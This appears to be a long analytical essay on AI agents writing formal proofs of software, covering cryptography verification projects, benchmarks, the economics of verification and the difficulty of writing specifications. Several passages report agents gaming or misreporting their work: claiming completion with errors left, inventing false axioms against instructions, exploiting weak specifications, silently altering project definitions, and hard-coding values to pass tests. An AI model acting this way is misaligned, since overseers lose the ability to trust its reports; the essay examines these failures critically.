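Finding invariants used to take much of the effort in verification, as with seL4. De Moura reports that for simpler distributed protocols, Claude Code can infer most of the invariants it needs within minutes. Invariants for harder programs can still be a problem, as one was for Spiwack's SAT solver.

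### Two proofs of Signal's cryptography

Inc. Russia's account of the half-day Signal proof is wrong about what Chuyue Sun's tool proved. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for arithmetic on an elliptic curve. Signal uses this library, but the Signal protocol, the rules by which two phones agree on keys and replace them during a conversation, is separate and larger.

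CryptoProver runs a coding agent in a loop around Verus. People supplied the library's code, contracts stating what its public functions must do, and a trusted collection of definitions and arithmetic facts that includes 48 axioms. They also divided the work into targets and set the order of the proofs. The agent had to come up with all the intermediate specifications, which connect the low-level arithmetic to the public contracts, and prove each one. It finished in 11.4 hours at a recorded cost of $466.99, without changing any executable code.

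The two-hundredfold saving mentioned earlier sets 11.4 hours against the original developers' five months, but Sun and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 11.4 hours exclude the time people spent preparing everything listed above, and the five months are calendar time, not hours worked. They expect the saving in human effort to be large but say they didn't measure it. They had also tuned the prompts and checks on this same library, which they chose because it came with a human proof to compare against.

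The agent's proof does not look memorised from the human one, although the human proof is public. The agent wrote 196 proof functions to the humans' 235, in fewer than half as many lines, and only 88 of them shared a name and file with a human one. The agent also wrote a proof for a second library, RustCrypto's chacha20, which had no earlier proof. This took 15 minutes and $4.14, but the proof is tiny and people had written the specification.

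The system around the model mattered a great deal. When Sun and colleagues gave the same model, claude-fable-5, the same task without their loop, tools or checks, it ran for 7.4 hours, cost $1,117 and reported that it was done, with five compiler errors and two verification errors left. An early version of their own system also overstated its success. It reported 97.1% of the library proved, but an audit found that 11 proofs relied on axioms the agent had made up, ten of them false for some inputs, and that five more had broken other proofs in the library. The prompt had forbidden both making up axioms and breaking other proofs.

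They traced every invented axiom to a long session in which the agent kept rereading its own growing history. When started afresh, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45. This is encouraging about the model's ability, but less encouraging for de Moura's view that a general-purpose model now suffices and only the platform remains, unless the platform includes substantial tools for monitoring the agent.

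On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof concerning the Signal protocol. Its system, AlphaProof Code, worked on the compiled Arm code of libsignal, the library that implements the protocol. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people and models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, experts reviewed every specification, and agents wrote the proofs. The project took four weeks. As a check, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into the code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered code was insecure.

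Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean for the mathematical reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for showing that the machine instructions implement it. That averages more than 200,000 lines a day, about the length of the whole seL4 proof. Lines are a poor measure here, though, because proofs about individual machine instructions are probably much more repetitive than proofs about a kernel's design.

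The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, by the count in Libnanews' *Signal*, and on assumptions about the low-level cryptography. That low-level layer includes code like curve25519-dalek, so the two Signal results partly complement each other. They can't simply be combined, because one is a Verus proof about Rust source and the other is a Lean proof about a compiled binary. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind did not disclose the cost and that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped up the analysis. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, said there was "a long distance to go" before the method would scale to all software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*.

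Agents have also verified other production cryptography in Lean. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes how a tool called Aeneas translated Rust code into Lean and agents then proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines. Claude Opus 4.6 completed most of them. Theorems with proofs shorter than 100 lines account for more than half of those lines, and only 14 proofs exceed 500 lines. Most of the work therefore consisted of many moderately hard steps, which suits agents but wears out human experts. The paper also compares three newer models on seven proofs that would each have taken a person hours, but it averages cost and time over successful runs only, so the averages exclude the money and time spent on failed runs.

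Cryptography is a favourable subject for proof-writing agents because its specifications are short and public, its code changes slowly, and much of it has few loops and no user interaction. DeepMind's researchers named medical-device firmware and power-grid software as possible next targets, but nobody has yet shown that agents can do as well on them.

### What the benchmarks measure

Each of these projects is a single success that people guided, on a task its authors chose. Benchmarks give models many tasks under the same conditions, so they show how often models fail. Most benchmarks consist of functions a few lines long. The model receives a formal specification and returns a program and a proof, and the checker determines whether they are correct.

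Two studies give a baseline for 2025. The vericoding benchmark of Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues contains 12,504 specifications across Dafny, Verus and Lean. Models did best in Dafny, where the solver fills in routine steps, and worst in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof. The tasks differ between the three languages, so the gap doesn't measure the languages alone. Shefer and colleagues at JetBrains tested models on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, using hand-curated versions in Dafny, Verus and Nagini, a verifier for Python.

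In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan (2026) tried two ways of getting better results. He trained open-source models on Dafny tasks, with the verifier's verdict as the reward. For Lean, he left the model unchanged and built a program around it that breaks a proof into smaller goals and sends failed attempts back for revision. His supervisor, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, was also an author of the vericoding benchmark. In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) tested whether agents can prove properties of ordinary Python programs by translating them into Dafny, using 103 correct programs and 103 buggy ones.

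| Test | Task | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding benchmark, 2025 | Write program and proof from a specification | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean | Writing the specification, large programs |
| Tan, Dafny | The same, after training on the verifier's verdicts | 9.7% before, 31.1% after | The strongest commercial models |
| Tan, Lean | The same, with proofs broken into smaller goals | 46.2% before, 69.2% after | Most of the benchmark, as this was a pilot set |
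| Yang and colleagues, Verus | Complete the proof of a given Rust function | 38% more tasks than the previous best system | Writing code or specifications |
| Lahiri, Python through Dafny | Prove correct programs, refute buggy ones | Proved 70%, refuted 46% | Longer programs, and proof that the translation is faithful |

The two Lean percentages match 6 and 9 successes out of 13, so the pilot may have been very small. On VERINA, a larger Lean benchmark, Tan's method solved 7 of 42 tasks that the model had previously failed. A newer model can bring larger gains than these. Lahiri found that less capable frontier models did much worse on his Python test, and he suspects that the ability may not have existed a year earlier.

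Scores like these can mislead in several ways, one being that models may have seen the answers in training. Yang and colleagues tested for this by disguising the programs without changing what they do. Their system still solved more than 73% of the tasks, while the earlier system fell below 50%. This eases the concern about their system more than it does for the field as a whole.

A pass also means little if the specification is weak or the agent can influence it. Tan's first round of training on Dafny seemed to raise the success rate from 2.2% to 58.1%. He then looked at the proofs and found that models had learned to exploit gaps in the specifications instead of solving the problems. The lower figures in the table come from a cleaned-up set of tasks.

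Lahiri let an agent translate each Python program and prove it, with no restrictions on the order of the work, and it "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. In his own system, the agent that translates a program does not see the property to prove, so it can't tailor the translation to satisfy that property. This system reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 92% of those verdicts were right.

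Half the programs in that test have seven lines or fewer. Benchmarks are much weaker evidence about programs in which many functions depend on one another, where an agent has to invent specifications for the pieces that also work for the functions calling them. Tan built Dalek-Bench, a set of Lean tasks taken from a verification of the curve25519-dalek library, and in May 2026 he described his results as weak. Three months later Sun's team had proved the whole library. The two efforts are not directly comparable, because they used different proof tools and models, and Sun's team had built much more around its model. Still, an early-2026 benchmark result on whole repositories is a poor guide to what agents could do by the end of the year.

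Composition remained a weak spot even in that success. In each of the five silent breakages in the early version, a proof that held up in its own module invalidated another. The unaided model made the same sort of mistake. When several copies of it merged their work into a shared code base, compiler errors rose sharply. Its last successful checks had covered single modules, and it stopped before the check of the whole library had finished. To catch such breakages, the final version re-verifies every file the agent has edited, together with the surrounding part of the library, after each round. This takes computing time but no human judgment.

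### What machine-checked mathematics adds

Models have also produced new mathematics in Lean, which checks these proofs the same way it checks proofs about software. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, for a few hundred dollars per problem, as The Decoder reports. If that price applies to every attempt, each solved Erdős problem cost roughly ten thousand dollars.

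Large formalisations of known results have also become faster. De Moura cites a mathematician who worked with an agent to formalise the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The work took three weeks and produced 25,000 lines, whereas an earlier formalisation took dozens of people more than a year.

How much a reader can rely on such a result depends on how much of it Lean has checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the others could contain errors.

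*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (November 2026), a paper in theoretical computer science, describes the limits of its checking with unusual precision. Agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. The Lean version covers every numbered statement of the paper's own argument, except for comparisons that rest on other people's results, some of which it assumes. The author personally checked the main definitions and statements.

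This shows that models can find long and original arguments, which is more than most software proofs require. But these success rates don't predict how well models will verify software. A mathematician can attempt 353 problems, publish nine and lose only money on the others. Someone verifying a library has to prove every function, because any unproved one may contain a serious bug. Sun's team started from a stripped-down copy of curve25519-dalek with 1,178 gaps, and the agent had to close all of them. An agent that tried each gap once, with an independent 99% chance of closing it, would finish the whole set about once in 140,000 runs. In practice agents try each gap repeatedly, so the checker's feedback matters more for software than the success rate of a single try.

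Models also have more to work with in mathematics than in software verification. Lean's library Mathlib holds more than 200,000 theorems, and Tan estimates that the body of verified code is orders of magnitude smaller than the collections of mathematical proofs. Specialists have argued over the statement of a famous conjecture for decades, whereas most software has no specification. Even if an agent writes one, somebody has to decide whether it describes the right behavior. Software also changes, and every new feature in a library can break existing proofs, whereas a theorem such as the Prime Number Theorem stays the same. Sun and colleagues list maintaining their generated proofs as a pressing open question. Spiwack's agent did well at repairing proofs after changes, but only in one small program.

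However, the typical step in a software proof is easier than the typical step in research mathematics. The thousands of short theorems in the Aeneas project didn't need the kind of new ideas that an Erdős problem does. So models' results in mathematics probably support Kleppmann and Dodds on whether models can produce the proofs, but they are little evidence about the rest of the work of verification.

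### Why proof search has no guaranteed end

Cook's remark that scaling "will always be a challenge" rests on results from the theory of computation, which better models can't change. Many of the problems that proof tools solve are NP-complete. One is the problem that a SAT solver like Spiwack's handles, finding true and false values that satisfy a formula. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but every known method of finding one takes, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the size of the formula. The general question of whether a program meets its specification is harder still. It is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program and specification.

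These results concern the worst case, and most code is far from it. SMT solvers routinely work on NP-complete problems and still run fast enough for AWS's access checks. Programmers also usually have some reason to think their code works, and this reason is often an outline of the proof. When Sun's agent got stuck on the hardest part of curve25519-dalek, giving the solver more time didn't help, but splitting the statement into smaller lemmas did.

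The theory rules out any guarantee that a search for a proof will end in an answer. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) notes that no verifier can be both sound and complete, so a tool that never accepts a wrong program will sometimes fail to verify a correct one. When an agent runs out of budget, the programmer therefore can't tell whether the program is wrong or the proof was too hard to find.

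Lahiri deals with this by also requiring a proof before the system reports that code is wrong. In one example, a function should add 1 to each number in a list and return the average, but the buggy version adds 1 only once, to the total. The agent has to find a list that exposes the error, such as [0, 0], for which the function returns a half instead of 1, and Dafny checks that the result violates the specification. If the agent finds neither a proof of correctness nor such a list, the system gives no verdict.

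Ding and colleagues use a language model to find bugs without formal proof. The model writes a specification for each function in ordinary English, based on how the rest of the program uses it, then steps through the code to judge whether it meets that specification. The system reports a suspected bug only if a test program confirms it. It checked AI-written programs of up to 143,000 lines, taking no more than two days on each, and found 522 bugs that the developers' tests and reviews had missed. No proof assistant checks the model's reasoning. In a trial on short Rust functions, the model predicted the output correctly in 438 of 444 cases. That is accurate enough to find bugs in bulk, but the absence of a bug report is only weak evidence that the code is correct.

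## Whether cheaper proofs make verification worth its cost

The economic argument for verification comes down to an inequality. Verifying a piece of software pays when

L > S + P + U

Here L is the loss from bugs that verification would prevent over the software's life, S is the cost of writing the specification, P is the cost of the first proof, and U is the cost of keeping the specification and proof valid as the code and tools change. Proof agents lower P. Kleppmann expects this to "totally change the economics", but how much it changes them depends on S and U, and on who bears L.

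### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to verify a small library that it will use for five years. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Cost over five years | Proof by hand | Proof 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Proof | $400,000 | $4,000 |
| Upkeep | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | $204,000 |

Cutting the cost of the proof by 99% cuts the company's total cost by 66% and raises upkeep's share of it from a quarter to nearly three quarters. Better proof agents would save the company little more, because even a free proof would cut only another $4,000.

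Cheaper proofs make some new projects worthwhile. If bugs in the library would cost the company $300,000 over the five years, verifying it by hand would lose money, but using agents would save money. If the bugs would cost $150,000, verification would lose money even if the proofs were free.

How much a project gains from easier proofs depends heavily on how its effort was split between specification and proof to begin with. Writing seL4's specifications took under 3% of the effort, so a project like that would gain much more than a program whose requirements change every month, at least until the kernel changed.

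&Truth claims that AI alone cuts costs a hundredfold, and the prices of recent agent runs suggest that this is plausible for suitable code. In December 2025, *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) estimated that verifying one function cost tens or even hundreds of dollars, with the cost recurring after every edit, and judged this unlikely to be practical. Eight months later, Sun's agent proved all of curve25519-dalek for $467, which would have paid for between two functions and a few dozen at the December prices. In *Vero* (2026), which tested agents on whole repositories, each fully verified repository cost between $106 and $464, including failed runs, depending on the model and its settings. The strongest setting cost the least per finished repository, and much of the money went to repositories that the agents never finished.

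*Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026) gives the most detailed account of costs on real code. It covers smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum blockchain. Agents proved that the compiled code of nine contracts matches a readable specification, taking six to 35 hours for each. The whole evaluation ran on two $200-a-month subscriptions within one month, though the flat rate may not reflect what the computing cost. The researchers first built a 49,000-line library of lemmas, and they give no cost for that.

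The work a proof will take is hard to predict. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, which grew out of a talk from late 2024, Dodds describes two proofs about Amazon's cryptographic library, one for a set of fixed key sizes and one for keys of any size. The two looked almost identical, but the second took nearly as much work as the first. A few tricky lines often take most of the effort, and he finds it hard to tell beforehand which lines they will be.

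Specification effort, S, may fall as well. *SpecAgent* (2026) generates specifications for C programs in about 28 minutes each, and contrasts this with one parser that took people five months to specify and verify. The comparison is uneven because the five months include finishing the proof of a real-world project. In the smart-contract work, an agent took one to five hours to specify each contract, but it was describing what existing code does. Agents have not shown a comparable saving in deciding what new code should do.

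### What upkeep costs

Verified code can need upkeep even if nobody changes it. Quentin Ochem (2026) gives an example in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, though he has a commercial interest as chief product officer of AdaCore, which develops SPARK. Seven years earlier, he had proved that some code for copying memory securely was correct. The code had not changed since, but the prover had, and some of the old proofs no longer passed. He knew how to fix them but estimated it would take several days, which he could never justify spending on code he already knew to be correct. With a few high-level hints, an agent did it in about an hour. He then had it simplify the proofs, which cut the time limit the prover needed from 600 seconds to 120.

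This is upkeep at its easiest. The specification was the same, and the old annotations already recorded why the code was correct.

Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou tested how much work it takes to maintain a proof when the code changes. They had agents update the proof of Safe, a widely used wallet contract, for four changes from the contract's history. Each repair took between 39 minutes and 1 hour 41 minutes, against 18 hours for the original proof. One change added 28 lines, roughly 4% of the code, and its repair also took about 4% of the original time. When the seL4 team changed a similar share of their kernel, re-verification took 17% of the original effort. The comparison is loose because the kernel was a much harder case, but it suggests that repair takes less effort with agents. Adapting the Safe proof to a different compiler pipeline took 11 hours and 14 messages from people, because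 the compiled code was so different that the agent had to build a largely new proof.

Small breaks are often trivial to repair. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) found that changing a single name repaired many of the proofs that broke when somebody restructured a short Lean program. Keeping the old proof may not be worthwhile either. In *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026), agents that could reuse old proofs succeeded in 14 of 24 trials, against 10 of 24 for agents starting afresh, but the gap closed once both had the same background information. If that holds generally, maintaining a proof means paying P again after each change, which is affordable as long as P stays low.

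Upkeep is much harder to automate when a change breaks the reasoning behind a proof. Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, reports on a verified garbage collector, the part of a language's runtime that reclaims unused memory. The original proof assumed that an older object never points to a younger one. Wang's project extended the collector to data that programs can modify, which made the assumption false. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed replacing it with the condition that the collector keeps a record of every such pointer. Wang judged this the right condition and supervised the repair. A later audit found the old assumption still in one specification. Had it stayed there, the theorem would have covered only programs that never used the new feature. Wang doesn't claim a measured speed-up.

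Agents can also cause this kind of damage. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a project that began with agreed definitions and theorem statements, with the hard proofs left open. After repeated AI-assisted repairs, a comparison with the original showed that definitions, assumptions and the project's public claims had all changed. Isabelle had correctly accepted every edit, because its kernel does not check which parts of a project an agent is allowed to change.

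People still have to review the theorem statements, and *ProofPatch* (2026) points out that these reviews can become outdated without anyone noticing. If somebody edits a definition that a theorem relies on, the theorem's text stays the same and its proof may still pass. The automatic checks that run on every change re-check the proof, but not whether the reviewer's judgment still holds. ProofPatch is a tool that flags the reviews a change has invalidated.

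Suppose that $100,000 of the example company's $150,000 goes to repairing proofs and $50,000 to revising and re-reviewing the specification. If agents also make repair a hundred times cheaper, but not the specification work, the total drops from $204,000 to $105,000, and writing and maintaining the specification accounts for 95% of what remains.

### Whether a proof can replace code review

If a proof can replace human review, as Kleppmann hopes, verification saves reviewers' time as well as preventing bugs, which makes it more likely to be worth its cost.

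*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that someone else normally reviews before it is added. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, so these changes are probably larger than at a typical firm.

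*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, changes with traces of AI authorship got a human review less often, by a median of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when every contributor was given equal weight, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors produced it.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Of those who answered the question, 56% said that keeping up with review had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier. Most respondents had used AI to review code, and most thought it made their reviews better and faster. But those who used it found it no easier to keep up, which leaves room for a method that removes review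 work instead of speeding it up.

A proof would remove only some of the work, though. In the same survey, 71% said their reviewing had moved toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. A proof that the code meets its specification doesn't resolve these concerns. Reviewers would have to do that by reading the specification instead of the code, which saves time only if the specification is much shorter.

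In the smart-contract project, the specifications were longer than the code. The nine specifications total 9,131 lines, against 8,229 lines of source code. They describe nearly everything a contract does, so that an auditor can trust the compiled code without reading it, and brevity was not a design goal. The project also proved that a simple token contract's total supply always equals the sum of all balances. A reviewer can read that property in one line, but it does not cover most of the contract's behavior. Kleppmann's saving therefore depends on finding specifications that are short and still cover what a reviewer cares about.

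*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes a stronger version of the claim, arguing that AI-scale development is usable only with machine checking, so verification raises productivity rather than lowering it. The evidence is the paper's own system, and no comparison team did the same job with tests and reviews.

### How buggy AI-written code is

If AI-written code has more bugs than human code, L is larger and proofs are worth more. De Moura relies on this when he writes that nearly half of AI-generated code fails basic security tests. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a similar figure, 45% of samples, with no improvement in newer and larger models. However, samples that a model writes for a test differ from code that developers chose to keep.

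Studies of real repositories are less alarming. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found AI-written code structurally similar to matched human code, with security differences that depended on the programming language. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) searched pull requests by five coding agents for security smells, patterns that often signal a vulnerability. Overall, the agents' pull requests were less likely than human ones to contain a smell. Claude Code was the exception, at 9.5%, about twice the human rate.

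At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that engineers later reverted didn't rise, even as human review declined. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects don't lead to reverts and that the revert rate doesn't measure how hard the code is to maintain. The survey gives some reason for concern about such defects, since 40% of respondents said they met subtly incorrect code more often than before, while 26% said less often. A Carnegie Mellon study from January 2026, reported by The Indian Express, also found that AI tools could degrade code quality and slow projects over time.

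On this evidence, AI-written code isn't clearly worse line for line, but there is far more of it. If quality stays constant, three times as many changes will introduce about three times as many bugs. The added code also needs specifications, so S rises along with L, and the inequality doesn't clearly shift in favor of proof.

### Faster approval in regulated industries

De Moura thinks verified code is valuable more because it lets companies ship earlier than because it prevents bugs. A firm that delivers numerical code for new AI chips spends months testing and qualifying it, and he expects this to take only hours once an AI can write the code and prove it correct in one pass. He bases his forecast about certifying aircraft, cars and medical devices on the same reasoning.

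He gives no example of this happening, and no independent evidence has appeared since. An anecdote from Dodds does support the underlying idea. A colleague at Galois asked a leader at a maker of high-assurance systems about improving correctness. The leader wasn't interested, because the company already believed its products were more reliable than its competitors' and did not win or lose sales over reliability. Compliance testing did matter to the company, because its engineers had to write millions of tests by hand, which delayed releases, and it couldn't sell its product without them.

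A company would be eager to buy a tool that shortened that process. But Dodds also notes that certification rules often require particular kinds of testing, which a company must still do even if it has a proof. Ochem, who sells proof tools to such companies, lists other work that remains after the proof, including checking the compiled code, validating its behavior when it runs and considering bugs in the prover.

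### Who bears the cost of bugs

A company counts only its own loss in L, but as Kleppmann noted, users bear much of the cost of bugs. Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library, went undetected through two years of code review and, by de Moura's account, cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars to fix. The companies that used OpenSSL paid most of that, rather than the few people who wrote it.

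Suppose that bugs in the example library would cause $500,000 of damage, but only 30% of it falls on the company. Verification at $204,000 would be worthwhile for society but not for the company, whose own losses are $150,000. Cheaper proofs can't fix this, because specification and upkeep alone cost $200,000. Liability rules could fix it, as could customers who insist on proofs.

Smart contracts are close to the opposite case. A bug can lose all the money in a contract, so L is large. Deployed code can't be edited, so one proof lasts for the contract's lifetime and U is almost zero. Ethereum caps each contract at 24 kilobytes, which keeps P small. Verification already looks worthwhile there, but few programs have all of these advantages.

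### What clients buy

Dodds spent years on sales calls for Galois, and most of the calls ended without a project. His explanation is that clients are roughly rational, and most formal methods projects fall below a client's break-even line.

Traditional proof projects are hard to sell partly because the client pays for definitions, then for lemmas, and gets most of the benefit only when the main theorem is done. When clients asked what they could get for a given budget, Galois often answered that it could write some definitions. When it proposed a project four times as long for eight times the money, most didn't call back. Testing is far more attractive in this respect, because the first few tests find a few bugs and the next few find some more.

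Proof agents could remove this objection. If a proof takes a day or two, the wait between paying for it and benefiting from it becomes short enough for a trial project. His observations predate the agents, and this is probably where they are most out of date.

His other objection is that "no one cares about correctness", meaning the last increment of it. Developers fix bugs that hurt them, but many have already accounted for the rest, and a tool that removes those competes with new features, hiring and overdue cleanup. He found this even among makers of vehicles and aircraft, whose systems are often built to tolerate faults. For such a client, L is close to zero, and no fall in P would change the decision.

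Clients also have trouble judging what they have bought. For the Amazon library, Galois agreed on a list of 30 or 40 technical caveats about what the proofs meant. He says the caveats drop away as a result passes from the engineers to the executives and then to the publicity team, until the company believes that its system has no bugs. When someone then finds a bug, the client is angry. Faster proofs would produce more of these results but would not make them easier to explain.

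### Cheaper testing

AI also makes the alternatives to proof cheaper. *Specula* (2026) has agents write a TLA+ model of an existing system from its code, check the model for errors and reproduce the bugs they find. Checking each of 48 systems cost $19 to $168, with a median of $57, and usually took under four hours. Ding and colleagues' English-language specifications, which were used to find 522 bugs, are another such alternative. Neither approach gives a guarantee, but neither needs a person to write a formal specification first, and a team can rerun either one from scratch after a change. They therefore avoid much of S and U, which make up most of the cost of verification once proofs are cheap.

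A proof can save only the losses that cheaper methods don't prevent. Verifying the library for $204,000 was worthwhile because its bugs would cost $300,000. If AI-driven testing costs $20,000 and prevents 70% of those losses, a proof can save only the remaining $90,000, and verification is no longer worthwhile. Dodds calls it gold plating to use proof only after trying every cheaper method. He thinks this restricts the market to a tiny number of security-critical components owned by very cautious organizations. But he also rejects using proof for everything, because code review and documentation have benefits besides catching bugs.

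De Moura replies that a capable enough AI can fit its code to any fixed set of tests, as can an attacker who studies them before planting a bug. His example is a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile large programs such as SQLite, but de Moura says that it hard-codes values to satisfy the tests it was built against. He concedes that randomized testing would probably catch this case. His argument is a good reason to prefer proof for code that attackers will target, but a weaker one elsewhere, since models have learned to exploit loose specifications too, as Tan found with his Dafny tasks.

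Testing also makes proofs cheaper. Donaldson recommends testing specifications, including by fuzzing, before spending money on proofs. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou did this, running between 1,325 and 4,025 random inputs through each specification and the compiled code to find disagreements. These tests and an audit by the agent caught errors in the specifications before proving began. On two contracts, the tests missed a known compiler bug that could leave old data in storage, and the agent found it only when it compared the compiled code with the specification block by block.

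## Who writes the specification

As proofs take less work, writing the specification becomes a larger share of the work of verification. But in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (July 2025), Mike Dodds argues that outside a few kinds of system, software has no precise specification to prove anything against, and that there are reasons to believe nobody can write one.

### Which systems have one

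Dodds imagines that humanity must produce a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, within a year. He thinks this is possible because CompCert has already shown how to verify a compiler, and he bets that it would cost less than a $2.2–2.4 billion run of Marvel films. He doubts that even this much money would be enough to produce a verified web browser, because the mathematicians would first have to work out a formal definition of a browser.

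He explains the difference with five features that useful specifications tend to share. These are applied to the two examples in the last two columns of this table.

| Mark | What it means | A compiler | A web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematically clean | A fairly simple set of mathematical notions can express it | The machine code does only what the source program allows | Layout, scripts, network traffic and user input all interact |
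| Easy to reason about | People or tools can use it to understand the system | Programmers can think about the source and ignore the machine code | The standards run to thousands of pages |
| Encapsulated | There is a clear boundary between inside and outside | Source code goes in and machine code comes out | Websites, extensions and the operating system all affect its behavior |
| Broadly agreed upon | Designers and users agree that the system should match it | Everyone wants a compiler that never miscompiles | Users also expect it to display pages that break the standards |
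| Stable under change | It changes little as the system evolves | A new optimization leaves it the same | Each new web feature adds to it |

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have these features, and they are also the systems people have managed to verify. Dodds hypothesizes that once a good specification exists, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive". He adds that even these systems are easy to specify only with today's tools, which took half a century to develop, so more systems may become easy to specify.

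Most other systems have too many specifications, all of them partial. Design documents, slide decks, user stories, tests and things that only the team knows contradict one another. When Dodds asked Galois clients for a specification, he might get two slides or 7,000 pages of prose. If his team found the system doing something the document ruled out, the client would reply that it didn't matter, or that they had changed it six months ago. Writing a specification with the client went no better, because each question about an unusual case led to another case that the client had never considered.

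Dodds doesn't blame the clients. Engineers rarely need a complete view of their system, and informal documents help people communicate because they can skip whatever isn't of interest. He also doubts that requiring engineers to start every project with a formal specification would be worth the cost.

### What happened with PDF

PDF should have been one of the easier things to specify, because the PDF Association maintains a standard, many independent programs read the format, and example files are easy to find. Galois spent several years trying to formalize it for SafeDocs, a project of the US defense research agency DARPA. The team worked closely with the PDF Association and built a new language, DaeDaLus, for describing file formats.

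A formal specification of a file format has to classify each file as valid or invalid and give each valid file a definite meaning. In a large collection of PDFs, some files followed the standard closely and were clearly good, while others were clearly bad because somebody had corrupted them to trigger a vulnerability. The team couldn't tell whether most of the files were good or bad.

Dodds attributes the difficulty of specifying PDF to the incentives of the people who make PDF readers. A user who can't open a document will probably blame the reader rather than the program that created it. Every reader therefore tries to repair non-standard files, and each does it slightly differently, so two readers can interpret the same file in two ways. A strict specification would reject many files that people use, and a lenient one would have to favor one reader's repairs over another's.

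The specification Galois ended up with didn't describe how real PDF readers behave or establish how they should. Dodds doesn't know how to get from there to a specification that people would accept. A proof agent wouldn't have helped, because the people who make and use PDF software didn't agree on how it should behave.

### How far cheap proofs would reach

If AI makes proofs cheap, Dodds expects that people will "quickly verify every compiler and microkernel, then find that we're stuck".

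Consistent with this, most of the projects that agents have completed since then are on his list or close to it. But this is weak evidence that the supply will run out, because any sensible team would start with the systems that are easiest to specify. Smart contracts are a partial exception, since many are ordinary business logic.

Dodds's conclusion is also mainly about complete specifications, and many useful properties don't need one. He mentions the borrow checker in the programming language Rust, which guarantees that a program has no memory errors. A browser could have that guarantee without a complete specification. De Moura wants proofs that a crash during a write can't corrupt an SQLite database and that a reader never sees a half-finished transaction, neither of which requires a full description of the database.

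De Moura's list of components to rebuild overlaps heavily with Dodds's list of systems that are easy to specify, so they could both be right: the stack could be verified while the applications on top of it remain unspecified. Dodds's argument is a stronger objection to Kleppmann's forecast, because Kleppmann expects programmers to specify the code they write every day. Experts in The Indian Express make a similar point about products such as social media services, where it is harder to tell correct from incorrect than in mathematics.

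### Whether specifying is the easier part

Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, which takes expertise and careful thought to read and write. He still counts this as progress, because writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand". He says AI agents could also help by translating between formal and natural language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable.

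The seL4 project supports Kleppmann's claim that specifications take less work than proofs, since writing its specifications took a small fraction of the effort. But a microkernel has all the features Dodds associates with systems that can be specified. Dodds claims that for most systems a specification can't be written at all, and Kleppmann's comparison doesn't answer that objection.

Comparing specifications with hand-written proofs also matters less once agents write the proofs. A programmer deciding whether to verify a function in 2030 will compare writing a specification with writing some tests, or with doing nothing. Specifications have to be easy to write by that standard too, and Kleppmann gives no evidence that they are.

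### A slow program as the specification

De Moura suggests using a simple program, obviously correct but too slow for real use, as the specification of a fast one, which would avoid much of the logic. The user and an AI would write the simple program together, then the AI would write the fast version and prove the two equivalent.

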